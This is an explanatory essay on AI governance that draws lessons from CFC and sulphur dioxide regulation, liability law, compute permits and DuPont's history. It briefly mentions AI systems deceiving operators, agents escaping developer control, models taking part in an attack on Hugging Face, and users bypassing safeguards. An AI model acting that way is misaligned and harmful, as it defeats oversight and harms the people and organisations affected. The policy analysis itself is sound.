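This calculation assumes that the company's earnings measure the whole benefit of the release. If users gained $10 billion beyond what they paid, the total benefit would be $12 billion, and a $10 billion tax would stop a worthwhile release. The calculation also treats a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as no worse than a certain loss of $10 billion. Many people would want a larger margin of safety against harm that nobody could repair.

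### How fast to adopt a technology that may prove disastrous

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study how quickly an economy should take up a technology whose dangers become clear only with time. Their economic model makes four main assumptions:

- Each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, whose productivity grows faster.
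- The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. People do not know whether it will, but they become more confident with every year that passes without a disaster.
- After a disaster, the damage in a sector that uses the technology is proportional to the technology's productivity, because a more capable technology does more harm when people misuse it.
- Some sectors cannot switch back. For example, schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after learning that they harm students.

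A sector should switch when

αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here Q_O and Q_N are the productivity of the old and new technologies, and g_O and g_N are their growth rates. The new technology's suitability for the sector is α, and δ is the damage it would do there. The left side is the immediate gain from switching. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which one would arrive if so, and η is the chance that the sector could not then switch back. The expression in square brackets is the present value of everything the sector would lose from then on, discounted at the rate ρ.

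In an example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20% chance of a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. Damage would range from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have switched to the new technology could not go back. The old technology grows by 2% a year. The table applies their formula to new technologies that grow by 2.6% and 3.8% a year.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors that should have switched, at 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, at 3.8% growth |
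|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

After the first two decades or so, the more promising technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that its capabilities grow faster, and so does the damage from a disaster. The other is that most of the benefit of a fast-growing technology lies far in the future, so a society that waits ten years still gets nearly all of it. Adopting the technology too early may cause permanent damage.

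This result depends on the damage being large. If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the new technology produces there, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner. People who expect AI to do limited harm can therefore accept the mathematics and still favor adopting it quickly. But if the size of the damage is uncertain, even a small chance that it is large justifies a longer wait.

Companies adopt the technology too early because they count only the damage they would suffer themselves. In one example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume that this is the square root of the total damage, so a company whose sector would suffer damage of 4 counts only 2. At 2.6% growth, the company switches after about 29 years, although it should wait about 40. Companies may also adopt in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms,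 which would then be among the first to use the technology when they should be among the last.

A tax on each sector equal to the expected damage that its companies ignore would solve both problems, but the government would need detailed knowledge of every sector. A single tax rate for all sectors delays adoption but doesn't change the order in which sectors adopt the technology, whereas a temporary ban in the most dangerous sectors does. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that some such ban is better than doing nothing whenever companies ignore part of the damage. The proof doesn't cover every ban, so the government has to choose the sectors and the end date sensibly. Combining a ban with a tax is better than using a ban alone.

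The figures are illustrative, and nobody knows the true values. A more serious weakness is that the economic model assumes people learn about the danger just by waiting. If they learn mainly by using the technology, it makes sense to let a few sectors try it early. The model also leaves out rival countries and accidents inside AI companies. It gives a good reason to keep AI out of areas such as weapons control or power grids for some years, but little guidance on whether a company should train a more capable system.

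### Why testing and liability work better together

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) looks at a developer's choice of what to build. A more novel algorithm is more useful, but its side effects are harder to predict. The developer can release it to everyone at once or first test it on a small group to reveal its side effects.

The developer suffers from these side effects too, but only as much as any other household. Suppose it can sell an algorithm to a million households for $100 million in total, and the side effects cost each household $1,000. The total harm is $1 billion, but the developer's own share is $1,000, so it sells the algorithm.

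| Policy | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| A regulator controls testing and release | Designs an algorithm that is too risky |
| Full liability for harm | Makes the best choices for society |
| Liability up to the developer's revenue | Takes too much risk at first, but withdraws the algorithm if the harm proves greater than the benefit |
| Liability up to revenue, with compulsory testing | Makes nearly the best choices for society |

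Approval alone fails because the regulator can reject a harmful product but does not choose the design. Among the designs the regulator would approve, the developer prefers a riskier one than society would, because it receives the earnings while other people bear most of the harm.

When liability is limited, it matters whether the developer tests an algorithm before releasing it. Once a test has shown that the algorithm would do $1 billion of harm, the developer knows it would have to hand over its entire $100 million of revenue, so it has no reason to sell. Before the test, the developer sees only a chance of such harm, and the limit on its payments makes the gamble look better than it is. Compulsory testing prevents this gamble. Its only drawback is a short delay for safe algorithms, which the developer can then release without official approval.

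These conclusions apply to harms that show up in a small trial, such as a chatbot giving bad financial advice. They apply less well to catastrophes, because Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the trial reveals the side effects perfectly and that harm grows with the number of users. A trial with 1,000 users would probably miss a danger that appears once in a million uses. If one of those users built a pathogen, the disaster would happen during the trial, despite the small number of users.

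### Would developers be careful for their own sake?

Ozone depletion did CFC manufacturers very little harm. Their owners kept the profits and faced the same slightly higher risk of skin cancer as everyone else. An AI developer would lose far more in a global catastrophe, perhaps including the lives of its owners and staff. One could therefore argue that the risk of such a catastrophe is not really an externality, and that developers will be careful without any tax or liability.

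This argument is partly right. In Guerreiro and colleagues' economic model, a developer voluntarily withdraws an algorithm if its own share of the harm exceeds its earnings. No sane owner would release a system that was certain to kill everyone, but an owner might release one with a small chance of disaster.

A hypothetical founder will gain $10 billion from a release that has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth. Economists who study pollution often value small risks of death at several million dollars per expected death. At $6 million, the founder's own 1% risk counts as a cost of $60,000. Even if he valued his life a thousand times more highly, the cost would be only $60 million, and he would go ahead. The expected toll for the whole population is 80 million deaths, or $480 trillion at $6 million each. The founder shares the risk, but he receives an enormous reward for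 taking it and everyone else receives very little.

Competition makes this worse. If four other companies are about to release equally dangerous systems, a founder who holds back gives up the $10 billion and still faces most of the danger. When five companies each estimate the risk of the same kind of system, the one with the lowest estimate is likely to release first, and its estimate may be low only because it made a mistake. A tax based on the company's own estimate would not correct that mistake, so an outsider has to assess the risk.

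### The American market in sulphur dioxide permits

Economists have studied permits most thoroughly in the case of acid rain. Coal-fired power stations emit sulphur dioxide, which turns into acid in the air and damages lakes and forests. In 1990 Congress set a national limit on these emissions and let power companies trade permits, as Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) describe in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*.

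Each year the government gave power stations a fixed number of free permits, each allowing one ton of emissions. Trading began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest generating units. From 2000 the programme covered about 3,200 units and limited their emissions to 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Companies could save permits for later years. Instruments measured emissions continuously, and a company paid $2,000 for every ton it emitted without a permit. Buying a permit was usually several times cheaper than paying this penalty, and nearly all companies complied.

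Trading reduces the cost because some plants can cut emissions more cheaply than others. Suppose removing a ton costs one plant $100 and another $500, and a permit costs $300. The first plant removes an extra ton and sells its permit to the second. Each is $200 better off, and total emissions stay the same.

Emissions from power stations fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though the stations generated 25% more electricity from coal. By 2021, the power stations in the programme emitted 936,000 tons, 94% less than in 1990, according to EPA's *2021 Power Sector Programs* (2023). EPA's *Acid Rain Program Results* credits later regulations and changes in the energy industry as well as the permit market.

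Part of the success was also luck. Congress had deregulated railways in 1976 and 1980, which made it much cheaper to bring low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to power stations further east. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about a third of the reduction in the early years to cheaper rail transport. But permits let companies use this coal, which a law requiring every plant to install filtering equipment might have prevented.

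Estimates of how much money trading saved vary widely. Studies cited by Schmalensee and Stavins put the saving at 15% to 90% of the cost of conventional rules, depending on which rules they used for comparison. Chan, Chupp and colleagues (2017), in *The impact of trading on the costs and benefits*, examined 761 generating units and found that trading saved about $200 million in 2002 compared with a uniform emission standard. Earlier studies had forecast savings of $784 million to $1.9 billion a year for this stage of the programme. Chan and colleagues consider their figure a minimum, partly because it ignores the value of keeping permits for later.

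Trading also moved pollution to more populated areas, because plants in thinly populated western areas sold permits to plants in the Midwest and East. Chan and colleagues estimate that health damage in 2002 was $2.1 billion, or 1.8%, higher than if every plant had kept to its own allocation. They warn against subtracting this from the $200 million saving, because the two figures cover different groups of plants. But the design was flawed because all permits were worth the same, although a ton of sulphur dioxide did more harm in some places than in others.

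The programme's annual benefits, between $59 billion and $116 billion, still far exceeded its costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion, though not for the reason Congress expected. More than 95% of the benefit came from people breathing fewer fine particles, whose dangers scientists understood much better after 1990. Lakes and forests recovered more slowly than expected.

By then the limit was much too loose, but Congress had not given the EPA the power to tighten it. The EPA tried to do so in 2005 through a separate rule, and permit prices rose above $1,200. In 2008 a court struck the rule down because it allowed unlimited trading between states, and the price fell from $315 to $115 in a day. The replacement rule restricted trading so much that a permit sold for 56 cents in 2012. Governments avoided this problem with CFCs because the Montreal Protocol lets them adjust its limits without a new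 treaty. Regulators running a permit system for AI would need a similar power, since AI changes much faster than coal-fired power stations.

### Tradable permits for computing power

In a 2026 World Economic Forum article, *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph proposes permits for the compute that developers use to train advanced models. He bases the proposal on the European Union's carbon market, which began in 2005. The EU issued too many permits at first and their price collapsed, but it later tightened the limit, and the emissions covered by the market have fallen by about 47%.

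Christoph's scheme would work as follows:

1. A regulator decides which training runs are "high-stakes", using the amount of compute and other signs of what the system will be able to do.
2. It limits the total compute available for these runs in a given period and auctions permits, which developers can trade.
3. Independent evaluators assess each developer's safeguards. A developer with good safeguards needs fewer permits for the same amount of compute.
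4. The regulator audits developers at random and increases the penalty for repeated violations.

Suppose two developers each plan a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the evaluators gave the careful one a multiplier of 0.5 and the careless one 2, the first would need permits for 5 × 10²⁵ operations and the second for 2 × 10²⁶. The careless developer would pay four times as much and could save money by improving its safeguards. Christoph would spend some of the auction revenue on auditors and testing facilities in countries that lack them.

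He chose compute because cloud providers already measure and bill it, but he acknowledges that compute is not the same as harm. He also thinks developers might split a large run into smaller ones to avoid the rules, and governments might use the monitoring system to spy on companies. He considers these design problems and thinks an imperfect price is better than none.

The sulphur dioxide market gives some reason to doubt that compute permits would work. A ton of sulphur dioxide was a reasonable measure of harm, yet trading still moved pollution to places where it did more damage. Compute is a much rougher measure, so the scheme would depend almost entirely on the multipliers. Evaluators would have to set them before training, without seeing the finished model, and a mistake could matter more than the total limit. Acid rain depends on total emissions, so it matters little which plant emits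 the last ton, but a single AI training run could cause a catastrophe even if total compute stayed within the limit. The permits for that run would go to whoever could pay the most.

Permits could still slow the growth of the largest training runs and make safety work profitable. They are better suited to AI harms that build up with total use, such as carbon emissions from data centres, than to an engineered pandemic.

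### Liability for catastrophic harm

A tax or permit system needs a new law and an agency to run it, whereas people can already sue for damages. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that such lawsuits should be the main way of governing frontier AI. He was replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability as a stopgap until governments introduce proper regulation. Weil thinks the basic problem is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and that liability deals with this directly.

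In most American accident cases, the victim has to prove negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. Following industry custom is no defence if the custom itself is careless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1932 case in which a court blamed a tugboat's owner for not fitting a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A receiver was cheap compared with the cargo lost without one. An AI developer that skipped an inexpensive safety test could lose a lawsuit for the same reason, even if its competitors skipped the test too.

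But victims would often be unable to prove negligence because, as *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out, the complexity of AI makes the facts of a case unclear. A developer could also take every reasonable precaution and still release a dangerous system, because nobody yet knows how to make such systems safe.

Weil therefore wants strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm its AI system causes even if it was careful. American law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Victims would still have to show that the AI system caused the harm. That would be straightforward after a cyberattack with good records, but very hard if someone had asked several chatbots for advice on making a pathogen.

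*Law Proofing the Future* says strict liability is possible but runs against the direction of American law, and favors private insurance like the policies people buy for medical bills and car accidents. Such insurance would compensate victims efficiently, but if potential victims pay the premiums, the developer saves nothing by making its system safer, so the externality remains.

#### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

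Strict liability doesn't solve the problem of the company with $100 billion that risks $1 trillion of damage. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate the victims. He proposes charging the company earlier, through punitive damages (payments on top of the victim's actual loss) in smaller cases.

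Suppose that the release also has a 10% chance of causing a minor accident that costs $100 million and shows that the company had risked something far worse. If the release caused the possible $1 trillion in damage, the company would be unable to pay $900 billion of it. That outcome has a 1% probability, so the expected value of the unpaid part is $9 billion. Because the minor accident has a 10% probability, a court would have to add $90 billion to the $100 million in damages to make the company's expected payment rise by $9 billion. The company would then face the full expected harm of its release and would not go ahead.

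American courts could not do this today because the law severely limits punitive damages, according to the forum post *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. A legislature would have to change the rules, and a jury would then have to estimate the probability and cost of a disaster that had not happened. A government setting a tax faces the same uncertainty, but it can employ specialists and revise its estimate every year.

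Developers might also eliminate minor accidents, which serve as warnings, without doing much about the catastrophic risk, as Weil concedes in a discussion of the post. He would therefore make punitive damages heaviest for accidents that developers can prevent only by measures that also make a catastrophe less likely. A system that deceived its operators and emptied a bank account might qualify, but a chatbot that gave a wrong drug dose probably would not.

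Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance. Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would argue for requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, along with strict liability and punitive damages. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that insurance brokers expect existing policies to cover most of the AI accidents seen so far, but treats catastrophes as a separate problem. It favours strict but capped liability, borne only by the developer, for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents.

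The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the amount of insurance available to it. This helps victims get some money quickly, but Kierans and colleagues note that the cap does not limit the damage itself. A cap for AI firms would make insurance easier to buy, but others would still bear any damage above it. Such a cap would therefore need to come with safety rules, much as limited liability needs compulsory testing in Guerreiro and colleagues' economic model.

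#### When someone else does the harm

Kierans and colleagues report that under nuclear law, an operator remains liable for harm by third parties if its security was inadequate. They think AI companies should likewise be held responsible for misuse of their systems. A developer whose model helped a terrorist could then not avoid responsibility simply by blaming the terrorist. The European Commission proposed a directive on AI liability, but the EU abandoned it in early 2025.

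AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make it harder to divide the blame. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes basing liability on who made the decisions. If a user hands a whole project to an agent that plans the work itself, the arrangement resembles hiring an independent contractor, and the developer would be liable. If the user and the agent worked together, a court would ask whether the user knew enough to exercise real judgement. Strict liability would apply mainly to simple tools with a defect, though the paper accepts that strict liability compensates victims better when no evidence of the interaction survives.

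*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers going further and making it a crime to create an agent that endangers society, even if the developer was not careless. It compares an agent that escapes its developer's control to a chemical that leaks into a river, for which British law holds the manufacturer strictly liable. Such a law would encourage developers to do more about safety, but they might already be trying as hard as they can. Users can still bypass AI models' safeguards, despite many years of research.

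Making developers pay for misuse would have the most effect before they publish a model for anyone to download, while they can still monitor users, block suspicious requests and withdraw the model. A developer deciding whether to publish would have to consider every crime someone might later commit with a copy. Some developers would then withhold models, including many that would have done far more good than harm.

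## Substitutes, and why CFC producers accepted limits

Taxes and lawsuits let a company keep selling a harmful product if it can afford the bill. The Montreal Protocol gave CFC producers no such choice, yet DuPont, the largest of them, came to support it. A common explanation is that the companies already had substitutes to sell. If so, the treaty is a weak precedent for AI, because no other product does what frontier models do. But if the treaty pushed companies to develop the substitutes, limits on AI might have a similar effect.

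### Did the substitutes or the limits come first?

Edward Parson, an American law professor who wrote a history of the ozone negotiations, thinks the limits came before the substitutes. In a 2011 reply that Grist published, he accepts that after the 1974 warning any competent chemist could list a couple of dozen similar compounds, mainly HCFCs and HFCs, that would harm ozone less. Within a few years the producers' laboratories had found possible ways to make them. But in 1979 DuPont reported that every candidate had serious problems, would cost at least twice as much as CFCs and needed ten years of research. The threat of wider American regulation faded soon afterwards, and within a year DuPont and the other producers stopped this research.

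In mid-1986 the EPA asked DuPont to describe the alternatives at a workshop. DuPont had done no more research since 1979, so it repeated what it had said then. This time environmental campaigners and EPA officials persuaded most people to take it as good news, because it meant that some of the alternatives would probably work with a higher price and several more years of development. Parson says the big technical advances began only in early 1988, after governments had agreed to halve CFCs. Engineers solved the problems one chemical and one application at a time, and their employers paid for the work because they feared the cuts.

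Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, considers this account overstated. He points out in *The Technological Egg and Regulatory Chicken* (2011) that DuPont identified HFC-134a as a replacement refrigerant in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. It also applied for more than 20 patents on CFC alternatives shortly before and after the treaty. In *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*, he adds that Congress began in the 1970s with the uses that were easy to replace and left the difficult ones for later. In his view, each technical advance made the next regulation easier to pass, and each regulation encouraged more research. He quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who called this a "chicken-and-egg situation".

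Pielke also argues that if industry really started work in 1986 and had workable substitutes three years later, the problem was technically trivial and has even less to teach about climate change. But Parson says only that the companies' early research left the main problems unsolved, not that they started from nothing. And a problem may look very hard before anyone pays engineers to work on it, even if they then solve it quickly.

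Both sides have sometimes overstated the evidence. Pielke's Dialogue Earth essay, *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, suggests that climate policy should put technology first because this worked for ozone. His later version says technology enabled political action "and vice versa", which is easier to defend. On the other side, Legal Planet's *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (2026) claims that alternatives to CFCs "were not known and ready to go". They were not ready, but chemists had known most of the molecules for decades.

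### When each replacement was ready

When governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, CFCs had replacements for some uses but not others. *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol* (Seidel, Ye and Andersen, 2015) and a study of DuPont's strategy by Smith (1998), a business manager, describe the state of the alternatives at that time.

| Use | September 1987 | Afterwards |
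|---|---|---|
| Spray cans | Other propellants in general use in the United States | Other countries could adopt the same propellants |
| Refrigerators and air conditioners | HFC-134a made only in laboratory quantities | First commercial factories open in 1990 |
| Foams | Promising chemicals known but not fully tested | New agents for food packaging by March 1988; for insulation and cushions, planned for the early 1990s |
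| Solvents for electronics | No proven substitute on sale | Citrus-based cleaner announced in January 1988, other methods later |

The history of spray cans supports Pielke's argument. Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would give up CFC propellants, three years before the American ban. But DuPont did not have its own replacement ready in the short term, which a spokesman blamed on the timetable, so its customers turned to other propellants.

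The spray-can bans also made the later treaty easier to negotiate. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, believed the bans temporarily cut world CFC consumption by 30% and showed sceptical governments that controls could work. He thought governments would have rejected a 30% target as impossible if anyone had proposed one at the time.

Refrigeration is Parson's best example. DuPont estimated that this market took about 40% of the 330,000 tons of CFCs that Americans used each year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Taking Steps to Protect Endangered Ozone*. In 1987 nobody had begun long-term toxicity tests of HFC-134a, the new refrigerant. Manufacturers also had to redesign their equipment, because they could not simply put HFC-134a into machines built for the old refrigerant. DuPont's 1980 patent covered a way of making the chemical, but did not show that people could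 safely breathe leaks for years or that a compressor would keep running on it.

In 1988 the EPA asked an international panel of experts how long new substitutes for CFCs would take to reach the market. The panel estimated five to ten years and said the biggest obstacle was the lack of worldwide limits on CFCs. Two years later, DuPont and the British company ICI opened the first commercial HFC-134a factories. Companies can evidently move much faster than experts expect once they are sure of a market, although the panel was judging chemicals that were already known.

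CFC replacements came sooner for foam food packaging than for foam insulation. The Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* reported that by March 1988 DuPont was already selling new agents for making the packaging. Some packagers could also do without foam.

For solvents, the dates support Parson, but only narrowly. Manufacturers cleaned almost all soldered circuit boards with CFC-113, according to Lea's *Restrictions on the Use of Chlorofluorocarbons for Cleaning Soldered PCBs* (1988). Four months after the treaty, Petroferm, a small company, announced a cleaner made partly from orange and lemon rinds, which it had developed with the telephone company AT&T. The EPA estimated that the cleaner could eliminate about 10% of ozone-depleting substances worldwide, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The two companies must have begun developing it before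 the signing. An abstract from AT&T's research laboratories, *Workshop on Cleaning Alternatives to CFC-113 in the Electronics Industry* (1987), shows that a specialist there was preparing to discuss alternatives that August. By then the negotiations were well under way, so the work may still have been a response to the expected limits.

### What patents show

*Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* (Dugoua, 2021) examines the dispute using patents and scientific articles. Dugoua counted the American patents and the articles that mentioned each year any of 14 molecules that experts had identified as the best candidates to replace CFCs. She compared these counts with those for molecules that have similar industrial uses but no connection to ozone. If chemical research had been growing everywhere, the counts for both groups would have risen together.

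Before 1987 there were few patents on the substitutes, and the number was not growing. After the treaty, the number of patents rose by about 400% relative to the comparison group, and the number of articles rose by about 500%. A second method, which compares the substitutes with a mix of other molecules weighted to match their earlier record, gives smaller increases of about 135% for patents and 180% for articles. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but both estimates are large.

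The timing also suggests that companies were not keeping a finished substitute secret. If they had been, they would have rushed to patent it once the treaty made it valuable, and the number of patents would have jumped immediately. Instead, it rose gradually. Hiding an invention would also have been risky, because a competitor might have patented it first.

Patent counts are imperfect evidence because one patent on a good refrigerant may matter more than a hundred on minor variations. The increase in patents also became statistically clear only in 1989, after scientists had published alarming new measurements and DuPont had promised to give up CFCs, so the treaty may not have caused all of it. Dugoua found that patents on substitutes not used in consumer products rose about as much as the others, which suggests that consumer pressure was not responsible. Dugoua (2025), the version in an economics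 journal, reaches the same main conclusion.

Her results also help to reconcile Parson and Pielke. Economic theory predicts that governments sign environmental treaties only when compliance is cheap, which seems to imply that substitutes must come first. Dugoua argues that governments and companies only have to expect compliance to become cheap. The first agreement was possible in 1987 because producers already knew of substitute molecules and thought they could manage a 50% cut if they invested enough in research. The agreement led them to turn those molecules into products, and their research lowered the cost of further cuts. Governments then agreed to a complete ban.

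### DuPont's decisions from 1975 to 1988

DuPont first promised to give up CFCs in June 1975, long before it did so. It said in a newspaper advertisement that if reputable evidence showed a health hazard, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". The campaign paper *Du Pont* reproduces the text. In making the promise, DuPont did not say how much evidence would be enough or who would judge it.

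Smith estimates that DuPont then lost a third of its CFC sales anyway, because of the 1978 ban on most CFC spray cans. American producers now had more factories than they needed, and prices fell. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) explain in *There's Money in the Air* that European companies kept their spray-can customers because their governments had not imposed similar bans.

DuPont spent $3 million to $4 million a year developing substitutes in the later 1970s, but nothing in the early 1980s. New scientific reports had lowered the expected loss of ozone, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more regulation. DuPont's scientists had found several possible replacements, but customers would not pay more for them as long as they could buy CFCs.

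The discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985 revived the issue. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began calculating what would happen if CFC production kept growing. Nearly every scenario showed a significant loss of ozone. They advised holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. The industry's association said it would accept an international limit, and DuPont said the same publicly in September.

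European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough. Parson traces the later belief in this breakthrough to a 1993 journal paper that, he says, uncritically repeated what ICI executives had said. The description fits a paper by Maxwell and Sanford Weiner on Britain's response to the ozone problem. Four years later, Maxwell and Briscoe wrote only that the Europeans had feared a breakthrough, and described DuPont's progress on substitutes as limited.

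DuPont did not want the cuts that governments agreed to in 1987. It had asked for a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. Smith says that DuPont lobbied between 1986 and 1988 to strengthen the treaty, but her evidence is a remark at a congressional hearing in July 1990 about a statement DuPont had made roughly a year earlier. That statement fits DuPont's position after it had decided to stop production, not during the negotiations.

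The decision to stop came quickly. The Los Angeles Times gives the main dates:

- **22 February 1988:** Three senators remind DuPont of its promise from the 1970s.
- **4 March:** Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, replies that the evidence does not yet justify dramatic cuts.
- **Mid-March:** An international panel reports that ozone has already declined over populated parts of the northern hemisphere.
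- **24 March:** DuPont announces that it will stop making the most harmful CFCs.

At first, DuPont gave no date for ending CFC production. In 1991 it decided to stop in 1996, sooner than it had planned, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991). By 1993 it had invested more than $500 million in alternatives. It was still making CFCs in 1995, and said the American government had asked it to.

### Why DuPont changed its position

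The scientific evidence explains the date of the 1988 decision better than profit does. DuPont refused to stop producing CFCs on 4 March and agreed to on 24 March. The expected profits from substitutes cannot have changed much in those 20 days, but the panel published its report between the two dates. A company official later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical, because DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986 and knew that the report would lead to faster regulation. The evidence could therefore have persuaded DuPont even if its managers cared only about profit.

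Fear of uneven national rules is the most convincing explanation for the change in 1986. The environmental group NRDC had sued the EPA for failing to act on its own finding that CFCs were dangerous. The settlement obliged the agency to decide whether to regulate American production, as NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* recounts. American companies might then have been the only ones barred from using CFCs. DuPont had lost sales to foreign competitors after the spray-can ban, so it had good reason to prefer a limit that also applied to ICI.

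Maxwell and Briscoe put more weight on profit. The main CFCs were cheap commodities that earned little. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few other companies had the skill to make them. Refrigerator buyers would hardly notice the increase, because the refrigerant is a small part of the price. But nobody would buy the expensive chemical while the cheap one was available, so DuPont needed governments to create the market.

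DuPont's research spending does not fit this explanation well. According to Smith, the company's research spending in this business, as a share of sales, was less than half its company-wide average in 1986 and 1987, and reached that average only in 1988, after the treaty. Managers who were counting on a very profitable new market would probably have spent more, and sooner. Pielke quotes the head of DuPont's CFC division on the opportunity for "a billion-pound market", but the quote dates from 1988. The hope of profit probably made limits easier for DuPont to accept, but it probably wasn't why the company first asked for them.

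The profits were also less certain than DuPont had hoped. Many electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning, or to soldering methods that leave nothing to clean, rather than wait for its new solvents. DuPont thereby lost the most profitable part of its remaining CFC business. Congress taxed the extra profits that companies could make as CFCs became scarce, and limited HCFCs, which DuPont had planned to sell for years. According to Seidel and colleagues, the price of HFC-134a settled at slightly more than twice the old price of CFCs, adjusted for inflation.

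There is little evidence that DuPont acted from fear of lawsuits. Neither Smith nor Maxwell and Briscoe report that liability influenced the decision. A person with skin cancer could hardly have proved that CFCs caused it, let alone CFCs from one company. DuPont's public promise put more obvious pressure on the company, because the senators could quote it.

DuPont's figures also fit Susan Solomon's view that CFCs were too minor a product to justify a long fight. The company sold about $600 million of them a year, roughly 2% of its total sales. In 1992 it said that stopping production would have "no meaningful impact on our financial results".

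### What could replace frontier AI?

A replacement does not have to be the same kind of product. Seidel and colleagues estimate that recycling, preventing leaks and methods that need no similar chemical have replaced up to 85% of ozone-depleting substances. Electronics companies wanted clean circuit boards and did not care whether a solvent cleaned them. Buyers of AI also want particular results. A hospital that needs help reading scans, for example, does not need a system that can also write software.

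*Keep the Future Human* (2025), an essay by Anthony Aguirre, argues for narrower AI systems. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. He thinks AI tools can provide most of the benefits people want, and he would prevent systems that combine high intelligence, broad abilities and the freedom to act on their own. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how valuable a specialised system can be.

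Buyers who switched to narrower systems would lose convenience and some capabilities. A small law firm can now use one model to translate a contract, look for problems in it and draft a reply. With narrower systems, it might need three products, and someone would have to move the work between them. Unusual tasks might have no product, because too few customers would pay for one. Narrow systems are also not always safe, since a program that only finds security flaws would be very useful to a criminal.

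**Present models without further scaling.** In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked developers in an open letter to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It argued that society could benefit from existing systems and take time to adapt. This option is the easiest for buyers to accept because they would keep everything they already have. They would give up future improvements, such as models that can finish longer projects without help or make more discoveries in medicine.

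A halt to larger training runs would also leave the dangers of present models in place. The OpenAI models that took part in the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 would have remained just as capable if such a halt had begun the next day. After a model is trained, people still find new ways to use it, for instance by connecting it to other software. Such a halt resembles the freeze that DuPont supported in 1986, which would have stopped CFC production from growing but allowed existing production to continue.

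**Designs with stronger safety evidence.** The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed one such design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate how likely statements are to be true, but have no goals of its own. It could also check another AI system's planned actions and block any that seemed too dangerous. A buyer could ask it why a factory's machines keep failing, but could not tell it to run the factory.

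David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues want something closer to an engineer's safety case. Their *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) describes a system with three parts:

1. A mathematical model of the world predicts the effects of the AI system's actions.
2. A specification states which effects are unacceptable.
3. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

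This could work for a power grid, where engineers know the equations and can define a failure. It is much harder for a general assistant, because nobody can list every harmful effect of advice on any subject. Buyers would have to accept a system that works only where such proofs are possible.

No company sells a frontier model built to either design. The refrigerant HFC-134a wasn't on sale in 1987 either, but chemists could say which molecule they wanted, which toxicity tests it had to pass and roughly how long it would take to build a factory. AI researchers don't agree on which design would produce a general system that is both safe and as capable as today's models, or on which test would prove it safe. Governments that limited frontier AI would therefore be relying on research that is much less certain to succeed than the work on HFC-134a was.

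Limits could still improve the odds of finding a substitute. Dugoua knows of no public programme that paid for research on CFC substitutes, so companies apparently did the research because limits gave them an incentive. AI companies spend heavily on making models more capable, and a law that let them sell a stronger model only with better evidence of safety would give them a reason to move some of that money to safety research. This might produce better evidence even if a complete replacement never appears.

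### What AI companies asked for in 2026

Some AI companies now say publicly that they want limits. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for others. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry should slow down and promised to admit evaluators too.

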